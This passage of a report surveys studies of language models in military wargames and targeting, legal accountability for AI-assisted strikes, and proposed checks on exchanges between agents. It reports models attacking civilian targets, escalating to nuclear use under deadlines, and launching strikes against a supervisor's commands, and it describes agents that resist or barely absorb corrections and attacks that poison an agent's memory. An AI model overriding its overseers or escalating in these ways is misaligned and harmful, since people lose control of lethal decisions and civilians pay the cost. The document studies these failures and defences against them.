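Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, adapted Rivera and colleagues' game to study targeting. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 each played 30 games, with six copies of the same model running six countries for 14 turns. The games were set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Drinkall counted attacks on purely civilian targets, such as hospitals and refugee camps. He also gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected death toll based on three past attacks, from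 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. (A dual-use target, such as a port, serves both civilians and armed forces.)

| Model | Games with at least one attack on a civilian target | Average civilian targets attacked per game |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 67% | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 17% | 0.90 |

Expected deaths per attack on civilian or dual-use targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A tool that looks acceptable at the start of a crisis may therefore recommend more harmful strikes later.

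Drinkall warns that the game's design may have encouraged aggression, because 15 of the 30 available actions were strikes, including five on civilian targets. Six countries with three actions a turn could take up to 252 actions in a game, so random choices would have produced about 42 civilian strikes. Even LLaMA-3.1 chose far fewer. The models avoided civilian targets most of the time, but in a real war even one deliberate attack on a hospital would be grave.

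### A nuclear crisis game

Payne's study shows in more detail how GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash react to an opponent. In each of 21 games, two models led nuclear-armed rivals. Eighteen games matched different models and three matched a model with a copy of itself, for 329 turns in total. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Payne scored the 30 possible actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions, not the scores.

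| Model | Used nuclear weapons, at least on a limited scale | Threatened all-out nuclear attack, or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played a side 14 times, so the last column represents one case for Gemini and two for GPT-5.2. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. In both GPT-5.2 cases, the accident rule turned a less extreme choice into all-out war, though one of those choices was already an expanded nuclear campaign.

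GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. In games without one, the median of its highest scores was 175, which corresponds to threatening gestures with nuclear forces. With a deadline, the median was 900, and it used nuclear weapons in every game. Its opponents had learned to predict restraint and were badly prepared for the change. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, which may explain part of the difference.

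If military models respond to deadlines in the same way, a handoff could make a plan more forceful just by describing the time available differently. In the port plan, the commander might want the missile battery out of action by day 3 if possible. An orchestrator that shortens this to "destroy the battery by day 3" gives the strike subagent a deadline the commander never set. No experiment has tested whether handoffs have this effect.

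The models also never chose any of the eight actions that ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The mildest action they took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of their choices. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. This resembles the growing cycle in the reaction model, but Payne's scores can't supply a multiplier because they label the actions and don't measure their intensity.

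The game gave the models reasons to behave this way, since each game had a winner and many scenarios described terrible consequences for backing down. A human comparison group would help show how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the game.

According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models in simulations and found that models could launch nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. Better reasoning did not remove the risk.

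### Results that found restraint

Jensen and colleagues at CSIS and Scale AI ran a much larger benchmark and found far less nuclear use. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and gave each version to every model five times, collecting 380,560 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, models chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

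GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so differences between models can't fully explain the gap with Payne's results. Part of the gap arises because Payne counted games in which a model used nuclear weapons at least once, and his games averaged about 16 turns. A model with a 2% chance of doing so on each turn would use nuclear weapons in just over a quarter of such games. The actual shares were between 64% and 86%, so the gap probably also reflects the presence of an opponent and the pressure to win. A model that is cautious when answering a single question may be much less cautious after ten rounds against a hostile rival.

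The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. If an orchestrator queried a subagent once and passed on the answer, the commander wouldn't know that another run might have given different advice. Consistent answers aren't necessarily restrained. Gemini was the most consistent model in the crisis scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers.

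The country being advised affected the models' answers more than the wording did. On average, models recommended a nuclear threat or attack in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States in the same situations. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this gap may reflect real differences in nuclear policy. If a model also predicts that North Korea will behave this way, it might classify an ambiguous movement there as a nuclear threat but not flag the same movement elsewhere. The benchmark tested advice, not predictions, so this possibility still needs testing.

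*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that restraint can depend on language. Nine models advised a fictional country on the last move of a game. Only their side had nuclear weapons, the opponent couldn't retaliate, and launching guaranteed victory. Each model answered 30 times in each of three situations and four languages. GPT-5.2 and four others launched in most runs under every condition. In English, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched when its side was level or ahead, but launched in 90% of runs when its side was losing.

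When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Touchent then kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. The model launched in 93% of runs when told to use English and 37% when told to use Japanese.

Touchent deliberately made a nuclear launch the winning move and presented the decision as an academic game, so the launch rates are weak evidence of what would happen in a real crisis. The effect of language could still matter in a coalition, because two allies using the same model and the same facts might receive different advice if their systems reason in different languages. A coalition orchestrator could mistake this difference for a disagreement about the evidence.

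### The case for better information and faster planning

Supporters of these systems expect them to make crises safer. Drinkall summarises their argument that AI can speed up decisions, give commanders a clearer picture of events and reduce their mental burden. Kathleen Hicks, when she was US deputy secretary of defense, said that AI could improve both the speed and accuracy of commanders' decisions. Rivera and colleagues mention the claim that models decide less emotionally than people, but question whether that is always an advantage.

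The reaction model supports part of this argument. If both sides want to match each other but overestimate each action by 20%, the intensity reaches 6.2 times its starting level after five exchanges. If better information cuts the overestimate to 5%, the intensity reaches about 1.6 times its starting level. A system that compares a doubtful photograph with a radar track could also prevent a false warning from starting the cycle. These benefits depend on the connected models correcting each other's errors rather than repeating them.

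More information can also make a crisis more dangerous. If one side learns to track the other's mobile missiles, the other may fear losing them and fire first. This can happen even if the tracking is perfectly accurate.

Faster planning can give leaders more time to think. Suppose a government has six hours to answer an ultimatum. If its staff need five hours to prepare the options, its leaders have one hour to discuss them and contact the other side. If AI agents prepare the options in ten minutes, the leaders have nearly six hours. But if the government acts as soon as the plan is ready, its leaders gain no time to think, and the other side has less time to prepare its response.

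No published study shows which of these courses governments would take. The US memorandum of January 2026 treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, which suggests that commanders will feel pressure to act early. Elbaum and Panter support using language models in planning, but note that leaders in a crisis often need to slow events down so that tempers can cool. A planning system can help them do this only if the headquarters doesn't treat a finished plan as a reason to act.

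## Who answers for a decision that several models shaped

When a headquarters acts on a plan and destroys the wrong building, a prosecutor, a foreign government, the officers' own superiors and the victims' lawyers may all try to hold someone responsible. They work under different laws and must prove different things, so a state can owe compensation for a strike even if no court could convict anyone of a crime.

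### Four kinds of accountability

| Kind | Who answers | What the accuser must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal liability | A commander or another individual | A crime took place, and the commander either ordered it or failed in the ways that Article 28 of the Rome Statute lists |
| State responsibility | A government | The conduct counts as the state's own and broke one of its international obligations |
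| Military discipline | A member of the force | Under the US offence of dereliction, the person had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it |
| A supplier's liability | A company | Its product was defective, or it was careless or broke its contract, and this caused the harm |

No member of the USS Vincennes crew faced a court-martial for shooting down Iran Air Flight 655. In 1996 the United States settled a case that Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice, agreeing to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian dead without admitting liability. Relatives had also sued the US government and companies that helped build the ship's air-defence system. A US appeals court ruled against them in *Koohi v. United States* (1992) because American law bars such claims over combat in wartime.

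In theory, a state is the easiest of the four to hold responsible. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, whatever a state's armed forces do in that capacity counts as the state's act, even if they exceed their orders, so nobody has to identify a guilty officer or a faulty model. The most important obligation here is to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake after proper checks breaks the law, so much of the argument would be about the checks.

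Militaries can discipline people whose mistakes aren't crimes. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military took administrative action against 16 of its personnel, including reprimands and removal from command, but prosecuted none. Whether anyone is disciplined depends partly on what superiors ask investigators to look for. WSOC-TV's *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* reports that an Army inquiry into that attack recommended no discipline. An official said that the inquiry was meant to establish the facts and that looking for wrongdoing would have required a different approach. Investigators conducting a similar inquiry into a chain of models could conclude that a database was out of date without asking whose job it was to update it.

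Suppliers to the US military have strong legal defences. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. This test fits language models badly, since nobody can specify in advance what a model will write in a handoff. A company might therefore find the defence harder to use, but the bar on combat claims that blocked the airliner families' claims could still protect it.

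### What a commander should have known

The Rome Statute is the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). Article 28 makes military commanders liable for crimes they didn't order. A prosecutor has to prove four things:

- Forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime that the court can try.
- The commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing it or about to.
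- The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or to refer it for prosecution.
- The crime resulted from the commander's failure to control those forces properly.

If a wrong strike began as an error between models, the case against the commander may fail because there was no underlying crime, whatever the commander should have known. The relevant war crime is intentionally directing an attack against civilians. If everyone in the headquarters honestly believed that a clinic was a command post, nobody had that intention. The models can't have committed the crime either, because the Rome Statute covers only human beings.

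Suppose a targeting officer committed a crime by sending a target forward after reading a note that the building was a clinic. The orchestrator left the note out of its summary, so the commander never saw it. In the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, ICC judges in 2009 treated "should have known" in Article 28 as a form of negligence and said that commanders have an active duty to find out what their troops are doing. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had used a narrower test, which required that the commander already had information that gave some warning. A commander who never asks about handoffs therefore faces more legal risk under Article 28 than under the older test.

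The prosecutor would still have to identify a check that a reasonable commander would have ordered and that would have revealed this officer's conduct. Test results might have shown that every model passed, and the staff, if asked, might have given the same summary again. No commander could read all the outputs behind every target.

A commander can be almost certain that a system will make a mistake without having any reason to suspect a given strike. If 1% of the system's recommendations are wrong and the commander approves 300 of them, there is about a 95% chance that at least one is wrong, assuming the errors are independent. Yet each recommendation is 99% likely to be right. In addition, Article 28 concerns crimes by subordinates, and most of these mistakes wouldn't be crimes.

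A commander is much harder to defend after a specific warning, such as a spot check showing that one subagent has been passing on targets without the notes attached to them, if he or she then carries on unchanged. This gives a cautious headquarters a bad incentive to avoid spot checks, because they produce evidence against it. The negligence test removes some of this incentive, since a commander can be guilty for failing to look.

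Agents also make it harder to separate what the commander ordered from what the system did. In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander tells an agent to maintain air superiority over a sector. The agent sets its own sub-goals for surveillance, identifying threats and intercepting them, then reorders them when a new radar track appears, without waiting for a person. The commander clearly gave the first instruction, but it is much harder to decide whether he or she should have foreseen the agent's later sub-goals, and courts have no experience with that question.

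### The responsibility gap

Philosophers described a version of this problem long before armed forces began to connect language models. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people can fairly be blamed for what a machine does only if they know enough about it and can control it. A machine that keeps learning follows rules that its maker never wrote and its operator can't predict. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept some harms for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

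Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). The programmers can't fairly be blamed for choices they could neither control nor predict, especially if they warned the buyer of this. The more the weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the commander who sent it. Blaming the machine is pointless because it can't suffer punishment. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

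Both arguments concern machines that act by themselves. A decision-support system leaves the decision to strike to an officer, but the gap may remain. If the officer sees only a confident summary, with the doubts removed several steps earlier, he or she formally makes the decision without much of the knowledge or control that Matthias thought blame required.

Choosing to use the system makes a commander answerable only for the parts that the commander understood and could have refused to use. An artillery officer can't say where each shell will land but still answers for firing close to a village. The same reasoning applies to a commander who knows roughly how the system goes wrong. It is less convincing when the system has changed since the commander accepted it, as when developers added data sources to Maven within 24 hours. In a coalition, the commander may never have chosen the ally's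 models.

The reply that the state always answers is stronger. A government can't escape responsibility by showing which supplier's model was at fault. Responsibility is harder to assign when several nations are involved. If country A's system sends a wrong position and country B fires on it, B answers for the strike because it had its own duty to verify the target. A probably doesn't, if it sent the position in good faith and with reasonable care. If both broke the law, the victims' state can claim against either, if it can find out what each did. But compensation from a government wouldn't satisfy someone who, like Sparrow, wants a person to answer for the deaths.

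A third reply is to have somebody accept responsibility for each part of the process in advance. Richard and colleagues recommend something similar for risks that testing can't rule out, with a named owner for each risk and conditions under which approval to use the system expires. They also warn that some behaviour appears only when agents work together and can't easily be traced to one of them, so a list of owners for individual models would miss it.

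Suppose one company's vision model labels an object "vehicle, 55% likely to be military". A second company's language model shortens this to "military vehicle", and a third company's orchestrator ranks every military vehicle as a possible target. The vision model included its uncertainty, the language model produced a short summary as requested, and the orchestrator followed its specification, so each company can defend its own product. Someone has to be responsible for requiring that the percentage stay with the label, and the buyer is the only party that deals with all three companies.

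Assigned duties can still work when the models come from several suppliers, provided they cover the handoffs between models. When several nations are involved, they work only if the allies agree on who may reject an incoming report and who must explain it. The person assigned a duty also needs enough time and authority to carry it out. An officer who nominally answers for 50,000 outputs a day but can examine only 100 cannot oversee most of them, and mainly serves to take the blame for errors.

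### Tracing a wrong strike backwards

Suppose an air force bombs a building that its records list as a militia radio station. The militia left years ago, the building is now a grain store, and the strike kills eleven people. An investigator starts with the officer who approved the strike and works back.

| Step | What the investigator finds | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Approving officer | She approved the strike after four minutes. Her screen said "militia radio station, two sources". | An exact copy of the screen, what she opened and for how long, and how many other targets were waiting |
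| Orchestrator | The two sources were an intelligence subagent and a strike subagent. The strike subagent had copied its label from the other. | Both messages, the instructions to each subagent, and the orchestrator's full output |
| Intelligence subagent | It found a database entry marked "last checked 2018" and left out the date. | The query, every result including unused ones, the model's version, and its memory at the time |
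| Database entry | The label was right in 2018. A reminder to review it went to an office that had closed. | The edit history, the original evidence, review dates, and the name of whoever took over the office's duties |

The officer is the easiest person to blame, but her screen showed two sources in agreement. Whoever closed the office without reassigning its reviews seems more likely to have neglected a duty. The people who set up the orchestrator may also have to explain why it counted a copied label as a second source. Without the first record, the investigator couldn't tell whether the officer saw "two sources" or simply didn't read the screen. Without the last, the inquiry would find the old label but couldn't identify who was responsible for it.

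Finding a mistake doesn't prove that it caused the strike. To test this, the investigator could restart the agents from a saved copy and run the case again. Suppose the system recommends the strike in all 20 runs without the date, but in only eight of 20 with it. Including the date would then have had about a 60% chance of stopping the recommendation. That might be enough for a civil claim, which usually requires showing that something is more likely than not, but it is far below the standard of proof in a criminal court.

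The saved copy has to date from the moment of the decision. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent that retains memory isn't the same system a week later, even if nobody has deliberately changed it. Rerunning the agent later might not show how it behaved when the decision was made.

### What researchers can measure

In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) automated part of such an inquiry for civilian test questions. A planner proposes an answer, an executor sees that answer and works through the problem, and a critic reviews the result. All the questions are multiple choice, so a program can compare each stage's answer with the correct one.

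A *repair* happens when a stage corrects a wrong answer from the stage before, and a *harm* happens when it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The *error origin* is the earliest stage whose mistake survives into the final answer. Suppose the correct answer is B. If the planner, executor and critic answer B, C and C, the error began with the executor. If they answer C, B and C, it began with the critic, because the executor had already repaired the planner's mistake.

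Barrak tested eight arrangements of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 673 questions. On AGIEval, a set of exam-style questions, GPT-4o gave a wrong first answer 40% of the time as planner, compared with 7% for Gemini. Barrak also compared chains that only passed answers along with chains that used structured, recorded handoffs. Accuracy was higher with structured handoffs in 17 of 24 comparisons, lower in five and the same in two. The largest gain, from 61% to 98%, was on programming questions with Claude in all three roles. Since the structured version also checked each output and put it in a consistent format, the gains don't show that keeping records makes agents more accurate.

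Claude's repair rate as executor was 10.01%, which is exactly 79 repairs in the 789 AGIEval questions it handled in that role. Barrak presents the repair rates as totals for all the experiments, but they match the AGIEval counts alone. Most of the 789 questions reached Claude with the right answer. Going by the planners' average error rates, about 160 arrived with a wrong one, so Claude repaired roughly half of those. A headquarters that wanted to know how well an agent catches errors would need the share of wrong answers it repaired, and could badly misjudge the agent from the share of all answers.

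Keeping these records raised costs two- to threefold compared with a single model, and the typical response time rose from about two seconds in the lightest settings to between 20 and 25 seconds in the heaviest. This delay hardly matters for a plan that takes days, but it could matter for a system meant to offer options within seconds.

The method also requires knowing the right answer, which in war may emerge only after the strike, if at all. It shows where an error started but not who was at fault. In the grain store case it would identify the intelligence subagent, whose output was the first to be wrong. It would not identify the copied source, because that didn't turn a right answer into a wrong one. Even Barrak's paper, a study of traceability, is inconsistent about which Claude model it used, giving 3.5 Sonnet in one place and Sonnet 4 in others. An inquiry would need to establish which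 one ran.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon hasn't published its inquiry, so the fullest account comes from unnamed officials involved in it, who spoke to Bloomberg for a story that the Los Angeles Times also ran, as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). They described old intelligence, a rush to finalise targets, cuts to civilian-protection staff and too much reliance on AI.

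There is strong evidence that the data was outdated. The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard base, and according to Just Security, the Defense Intelligence Agency's label for the building dated from that time. Satellite images show that walls had separated the school from the base by 2017. According to officials cited in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that staff reviewed the building again in later years without correcting that database. It is puzzling that targeting officials reportedly used seven-year-old images that didn't show the school, since a commercial image from 2018 shows a football pitch and brightly painted walls.

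The role of AI is less certain. In March, officials told the New York Times that AI was unlikely to be the cause, according to Gizmodo. By September, officials involved in the inquiry said some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Both accounts can be true, because the wrong label came from people and the staff may then have trusted software to catch it. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but this doesn't establish that the school was one of them. The documented break was between two databases, and there is no public evidence that Maven malfunctioned or that the error arose between two models.

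Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If that is right and the staff assumed otherwise, each side may have thought the other was responsible for catching old entries. The company has since built tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target.

In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, and that the United States had acted recklessly, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction needs, and ICC judges have generally required more than recklessness. Neither the United States nor Iran is a party to the Rome Statute, so the ICC could act only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the Security Council referred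 the case.

Pentagon officials intend to hold their report on the Iran school strike until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A House bill would require them to give it to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but the 30 days wouldn't start until somebody declared the report finished. Officials have described it as all but complete for several months.

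## Checks built into the exchange between models

Analysts reportedly noticed in 2019 that the building in Minab had changed, but the main targeting database kept the building's old label. Engineers have proposed checks that could catch such failures while models are still exchanging information. The checks would apply to a message in roughly this order: a label that records the message's source, a validator at the handoff, a rule that blocks certain actions until a person authorises them, and a log that permits replay. If the message turns out to be false, a correction has to reach every model that used it.

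Researchers have tried most of these checks on civilian tasks such as coding, customer service and travel planning. There are no public results from a military planning or targeting system, so the military examples below are invented.

### Provenance labels

*Provenance* is the record of where a piece of information came from and what people or models have done to it. If a vision model reports a missile launcher in a wood, its message might carry the label "drone image 17, taken at 06:10, labelled by the vision model". A language model that summarises the message would add its own name to the label. A program can use these labels to spot false corroboration and to flag a claim once its image is too old.

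A label can correctly name a claim's source even when the claim is false. If the vision model mistook a truck for a launcher, the label would still correctly name image 17. The wording can also change while the label stays the same, as when "possible launcher" becomes "launcher" and then "active launcher". In a test by Li and colleagues, a classifier that judged updates by their provenance let through 20 of 240 attacks, all of which involved a trusted source's claim changing meaning in small steps.

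Writing a label should take almost no time compared with the seconds a language model needs to answer. The engineering is harder, because each model and database has to write its part of the label when it creates the item. Richard and colleagues report that systems seldom do this for the contents of an agent's memory. In a coalition, an ally might remove the source from a message to protect a secret. The receiving system would then have to treat the message as unverified, even if the intelligence was good.

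### Validation by a separate agent

A model that reviews its own work can miss the same error twice. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) therefore gives the review to separate agents, which check an output before release and again on arrival. Some checks test whether a single output has the right format, makes sense, keeps the facts it was given and obeys the stated limits. Others compare agents, for example to see whether they agree on shared facts and whether each step comes after the steps it depends on.

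One of their test problems was planning a family dinner. When a flight was delayed by three hours, the language model Claude 3.7 produced a new plan that left a turkey unattended in the oven, allowed 30 minutes for an hour's drive and 90 minutes for two hours of cooking, and scheduled dinner half an hour late. The model's instructions ruled out all four mistakes. A validator given only a short list of limits is less likely to overlook one. Such a validator could catch the conflict between the fuel and strike dates in the port plan.

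A validator can still pass a well-formed message that is false. Chang and Geng's "factual validation" checks whether later messages preserve the facts supplied earlier, not whether those facts were true. If an early message wrongly reports a launcher in the wood, the validator will pass later messages that repeat the error.

The evidence for SagaLLM is also thin. Chang and Geng tried it on four civilian planning problems in March 2025. They describe its advantages in words such as "always" and "guaranteed", but report no success rates or running times. GPT-o1, one of the models they compared it with, met all the stated limits of the revised dinner problem without a validator.

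Xie and colleagues tested a stricter kind of validation. Their program splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. It passes on claims that follow from the record and returns to the sender any that contradict it. The program has three settings for the remaining, uncertain claims. The fast setting forwards them with a warning, the balanced setting verifies those from agents that many others rely on, and the strict setting verifies them all.

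| Setting | Runs in which the false claim stayed out of the final result | Average time per safe run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 92 seconds |
| Fast | 89% | 150 seconds |
| Balanced | 93% | 180 seconds |
| Strict | 94% | 218 seconds |

The fast setting provided most of the benefit. Switching from fast to strict added 68 seconds and kept the false claim out of only five more runs in a hundred. Blocking messages mattered much more. When the researchers kept detection but removed blocking, only 3.1% of runs stayed free of the false claim, compared with 2.2% with no protection.

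Two rival methods looked fairly safe by the same measure, keeping the false claim out in 79% and 76% of runs, but they produced a usable and uncontaminated result in only 11% and 16%. A headquarters that counted only blocked errors could therefore choose a check that also stops most useful work.

The record of confirmed claims is a weak point. If a false claim gets into it, the program will pass messages that agree with that claim and send back true ones that contradict it. For example, if the record lists a launcher that is really a truck, a patrol could report the mistake, but the program would drop the report after a set number of attempts. This is an inference from the program's rules, and the published results don't show how often it would happen.

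### Blocking an action until a person authorises it

Some actions are serious enough that a system should stop before taking them, regardless of what the validators conclude. Richard and colleagues describe rules that name the types of action needing prior authorisation, which might include tasking an armed drone. As with the earlier rule on old images, an ordinary program applies these rules when a model's output becomes a command to a tool.

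These rules apply to actions, and most handoffs aren't actions. The false launcher can pass from the image into a summary, the common operating picture and a strike plan without triggering any rule. The program stops the process only when an agent tries to task the drone, and by then the officer is reviewing a finished case for the strike. A rule also has to be precise. No program can check whether an action complies with a reasonable order like "Secure the crossing."

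How long a check takes depends on what performs it. *AgentSpec* (2025) and *VIGIL* (2026) compare an agent's actions with rules, although VIGIL first needs a language model to translate its rules into a form that a program can check. *AgentBouncer* (2026) uses a language model to judge critical commands from coding agents. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) controls the order of actions. In a headquarters, this could prevent anyone from assigning a weapon before an analyst has validated the target.

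| Check | Added time | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 1 to 3 milliseconds per check | *AgentSpec* |
| Rule that a language model translates first | 4.4 seconds per run | *VIGIL* |
| Judgement by a language model | 48 seconds on a 60-second task | *AgentBouncer* |
| Rules on the order of actions | 147 seconds on a 333-second task | *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* |

AgentBouncer made an average of 7.8 judgements in 48 seconds, or about one every six seconds. At that rate, checking ten handoffs in a row would add about a minute. If an officer took ten minutes over each, the checks would add an hour and 40 minutes. Human authorisation is by far the slowest check, so a headquarters can use it only for a small share of actions.

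A check that takes milliseconds can still slow the work. In the study of action order, agents under AgentSpec's rules took 76 seconds longer than unrestricted ones, probably because a blocked agent has to find another way to do the task. *Soteria* (2026) points out that blocking can also save time by stopping an agent before it gets far with a wrong approach. Soteria's agents broke no rules in five runs of an airline customer-service test, but they completed only 50.8% of the tasks within those rules. They completed 60% when given more attempts at planning.

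### Logs and replay

A log that permits replay has to contain every model's answers, tool results and retrieved documents. Investigators can then rerun the case with the recorded responses in place of live ones and see exactly what each model received. To test whether one item caused the result, as in the grain store case, they still need repeated runs in which the models generate new answers.

Xie and colleagues' screening program also works on old logs, including those of systems that ran without it. It can find the message that introduced a false claim and the agents that repeated it. A headquarters could use it to review past exchanges without delaying current ones.

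A log can also help during an operation. In another of Chang and Geng's problems, a traffic alert arrived at 1 pm, and the language model DeepSeek R1 sent a driver to the airport even though the driver had already arrived there at 12:40. Their system keeps a log of completed actions, which the planner can't alter. In the port plan, such a log would stop an agent from planning as if the launchers were still in camp.

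A log misses any exchange outside the recorded channels, such as a phone call between two officers. Richard and colleagues add that a trace shows which items an agent used but not which of them changed its behaviour. Recording should add little delay, because the next model doesn't have to wait for anyone to read the log.

### Corrections that reach every copy

Suppose a patrol reaches the wood and finds a truck. The system first has to establish that the patrol's report replaces the old label. Richard and colleagues cite research in which a system stored old and updated memories together and couldn't determine which was authoritative. The system then has to find every output that relied on the label, which it can do only if it recorded those links when it created each one.

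Chang and Geng borrow a method from databases, called a *saga*, in which designers pair every step with another that reverses it. If the fourth step fails, the system reverses the third, then the second, then the first. A travel-booking system, for example, cancels the hotel if it can't book the flight. A military system could recall a drone or cancel a fuel delivery in the same way, but no step can reverse a missile strike. Another approach restores the whole system to a state saved before the error, but this also discards anything true that the system has learned since that state was saved.

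Corrections don't reach copies of a claim that have no link to the original. A language model may have paraphrased the claim without its label, an ally may hold it on a separate network, or an officer may remember it from the morning briefing.

Speed matters because models continue to use the false claim until the correction arrives. Suppose ten models each use it once a minute, and the correction reaches one more model every 30 seconds. Reaching them all takes five minutes, during which they produce about 27 more outputs based on the claim. A system could reduce this number by immediately telling all ten to stop using the claim and repairing their plans afterwards. Richard and colleagues regard timing as a key limitation of such corrections in command and control.

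### Auditable belief updates

It is easier to keep a false claim out of an agent's memory than to chase its copies later. Li and colleagues place their check at the moment when an agent is about to store a claim. They call a stored claim that guides later actions a "belief", without suggesting that the model believes anything. The check has three stages:

- **Propose.** A language model extracts the claim and its evidence from a message, and suggests how much the agent's confidence should change.
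- **Verify.** The system checks identifiers, times and signatures, and traces each source to its origin. Sources with the same origin don't count as independent.
- **Commit.** The system accepts the change, reduces it, holds it for verification or rejects it.

The system reduces any change that exceeds this limit:

limit = η × Q × (1 − u) × (1 − r)

Q is the quality of the evidence, u is the uncertainty about the claim, and r is how much the message relies on pressure, such as urgency or repetition. All three range from 0 to 1. The designers choose the scale factor η.

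Suppose η is 1 and a radar track and a patrol both support the claim about the launcher, so that Q is 0.8, u is 0.25 and r is 0. The limit is then 0.6, and the agent's confidence could rise from 0.2 to at most 0.8. An urgent message that rests on one old image might have a Q of 0.3, a u of 0.5 and an r of 0.4. The limit would then be 0.09, so confidence could rise from 0.2 only to 0.29, and not at all if the system's minimum for Q is above 0.3. An adversary could try to get around the limit by sending the message ten times, so the system also compares the total change in confidence with the total evidence.

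The penalty for urgency could be a problem in war, because a true warning of an incoming missile is also urgent and may come from a single sensor.

Li and colleagues tested small civilian prototypes. In the most relevant test, an agent received four rounds of messages, some of which repeated one source, drifted in meaning or raised confidence beyond what the evidence supported.

| Defence | Unsafe updates stored, out of 240 attacks | Harmless updates blocked, out of 219 |
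|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 0 |
| List of verified sources | 24 | 0 |
| Provenance classifier | 20 | 10 |
| Full system | 0 | 0 |

When the researchers removed the checks for shared sources and accumulated changes, the number of unsafe updates went back to 74, so those two checks seem to account for the whole benefit in this test. In another test, with 400 attacks on an agent's tools and memory, the system cut the attacks' success rate from 6.5% to zero, but so did a plain list of trusted tools.

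A third test used 1,013 deceptive requests that combined text and images. An automatic judge rated 67.9% of the unprotected model's responses unsafe, and the system reduced this to 8.2%. It also blocked 2.5% of harmless cases. If that rate applied to the 50,000 outputs a day in the earlier example, the system would wrongly hold about 1,235 of them. But with a threshold chosen to block at most 1% of harmless cases, the system stopped none of the unsafe responses.

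The researchers haven't reported how long their checks take, and they leave forged provenance and corrupted source registries to future work. They also treat the accuracy of a source as a separate question, so a faulty sensor could still put a false claim into memory even if no one has tampered with it.

### The Control Quality Score

All these checks examine messages or actions one at a time. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a running score of how much control people still have over a group of military agents as a whole. The framework identifies six ways to lose control and assigns each a measure from 0 (no control) to 1 (full control).

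| Failure | What happens | Measure | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | An agent understands an order differently from the operator | 1 minus the average distance between intended and actual meanings | Below 0.7 |
| Correction absorption | An agent accepts a correction but barely changes what it does | Actual change divided by intended change, as a share of a target | Below 0.6 |
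| Belief resistance | An agent's own evidence outweighs the operator's judgement | 1 minus the largest gap between their confidence in any key assessment, as a share of a maximum gap | Below 0.6 |
| Commitment irreversibility | Small authorised actions add up to something nobody can undo | Share of an "irreversibility budget" that remains | Below 0.3 |
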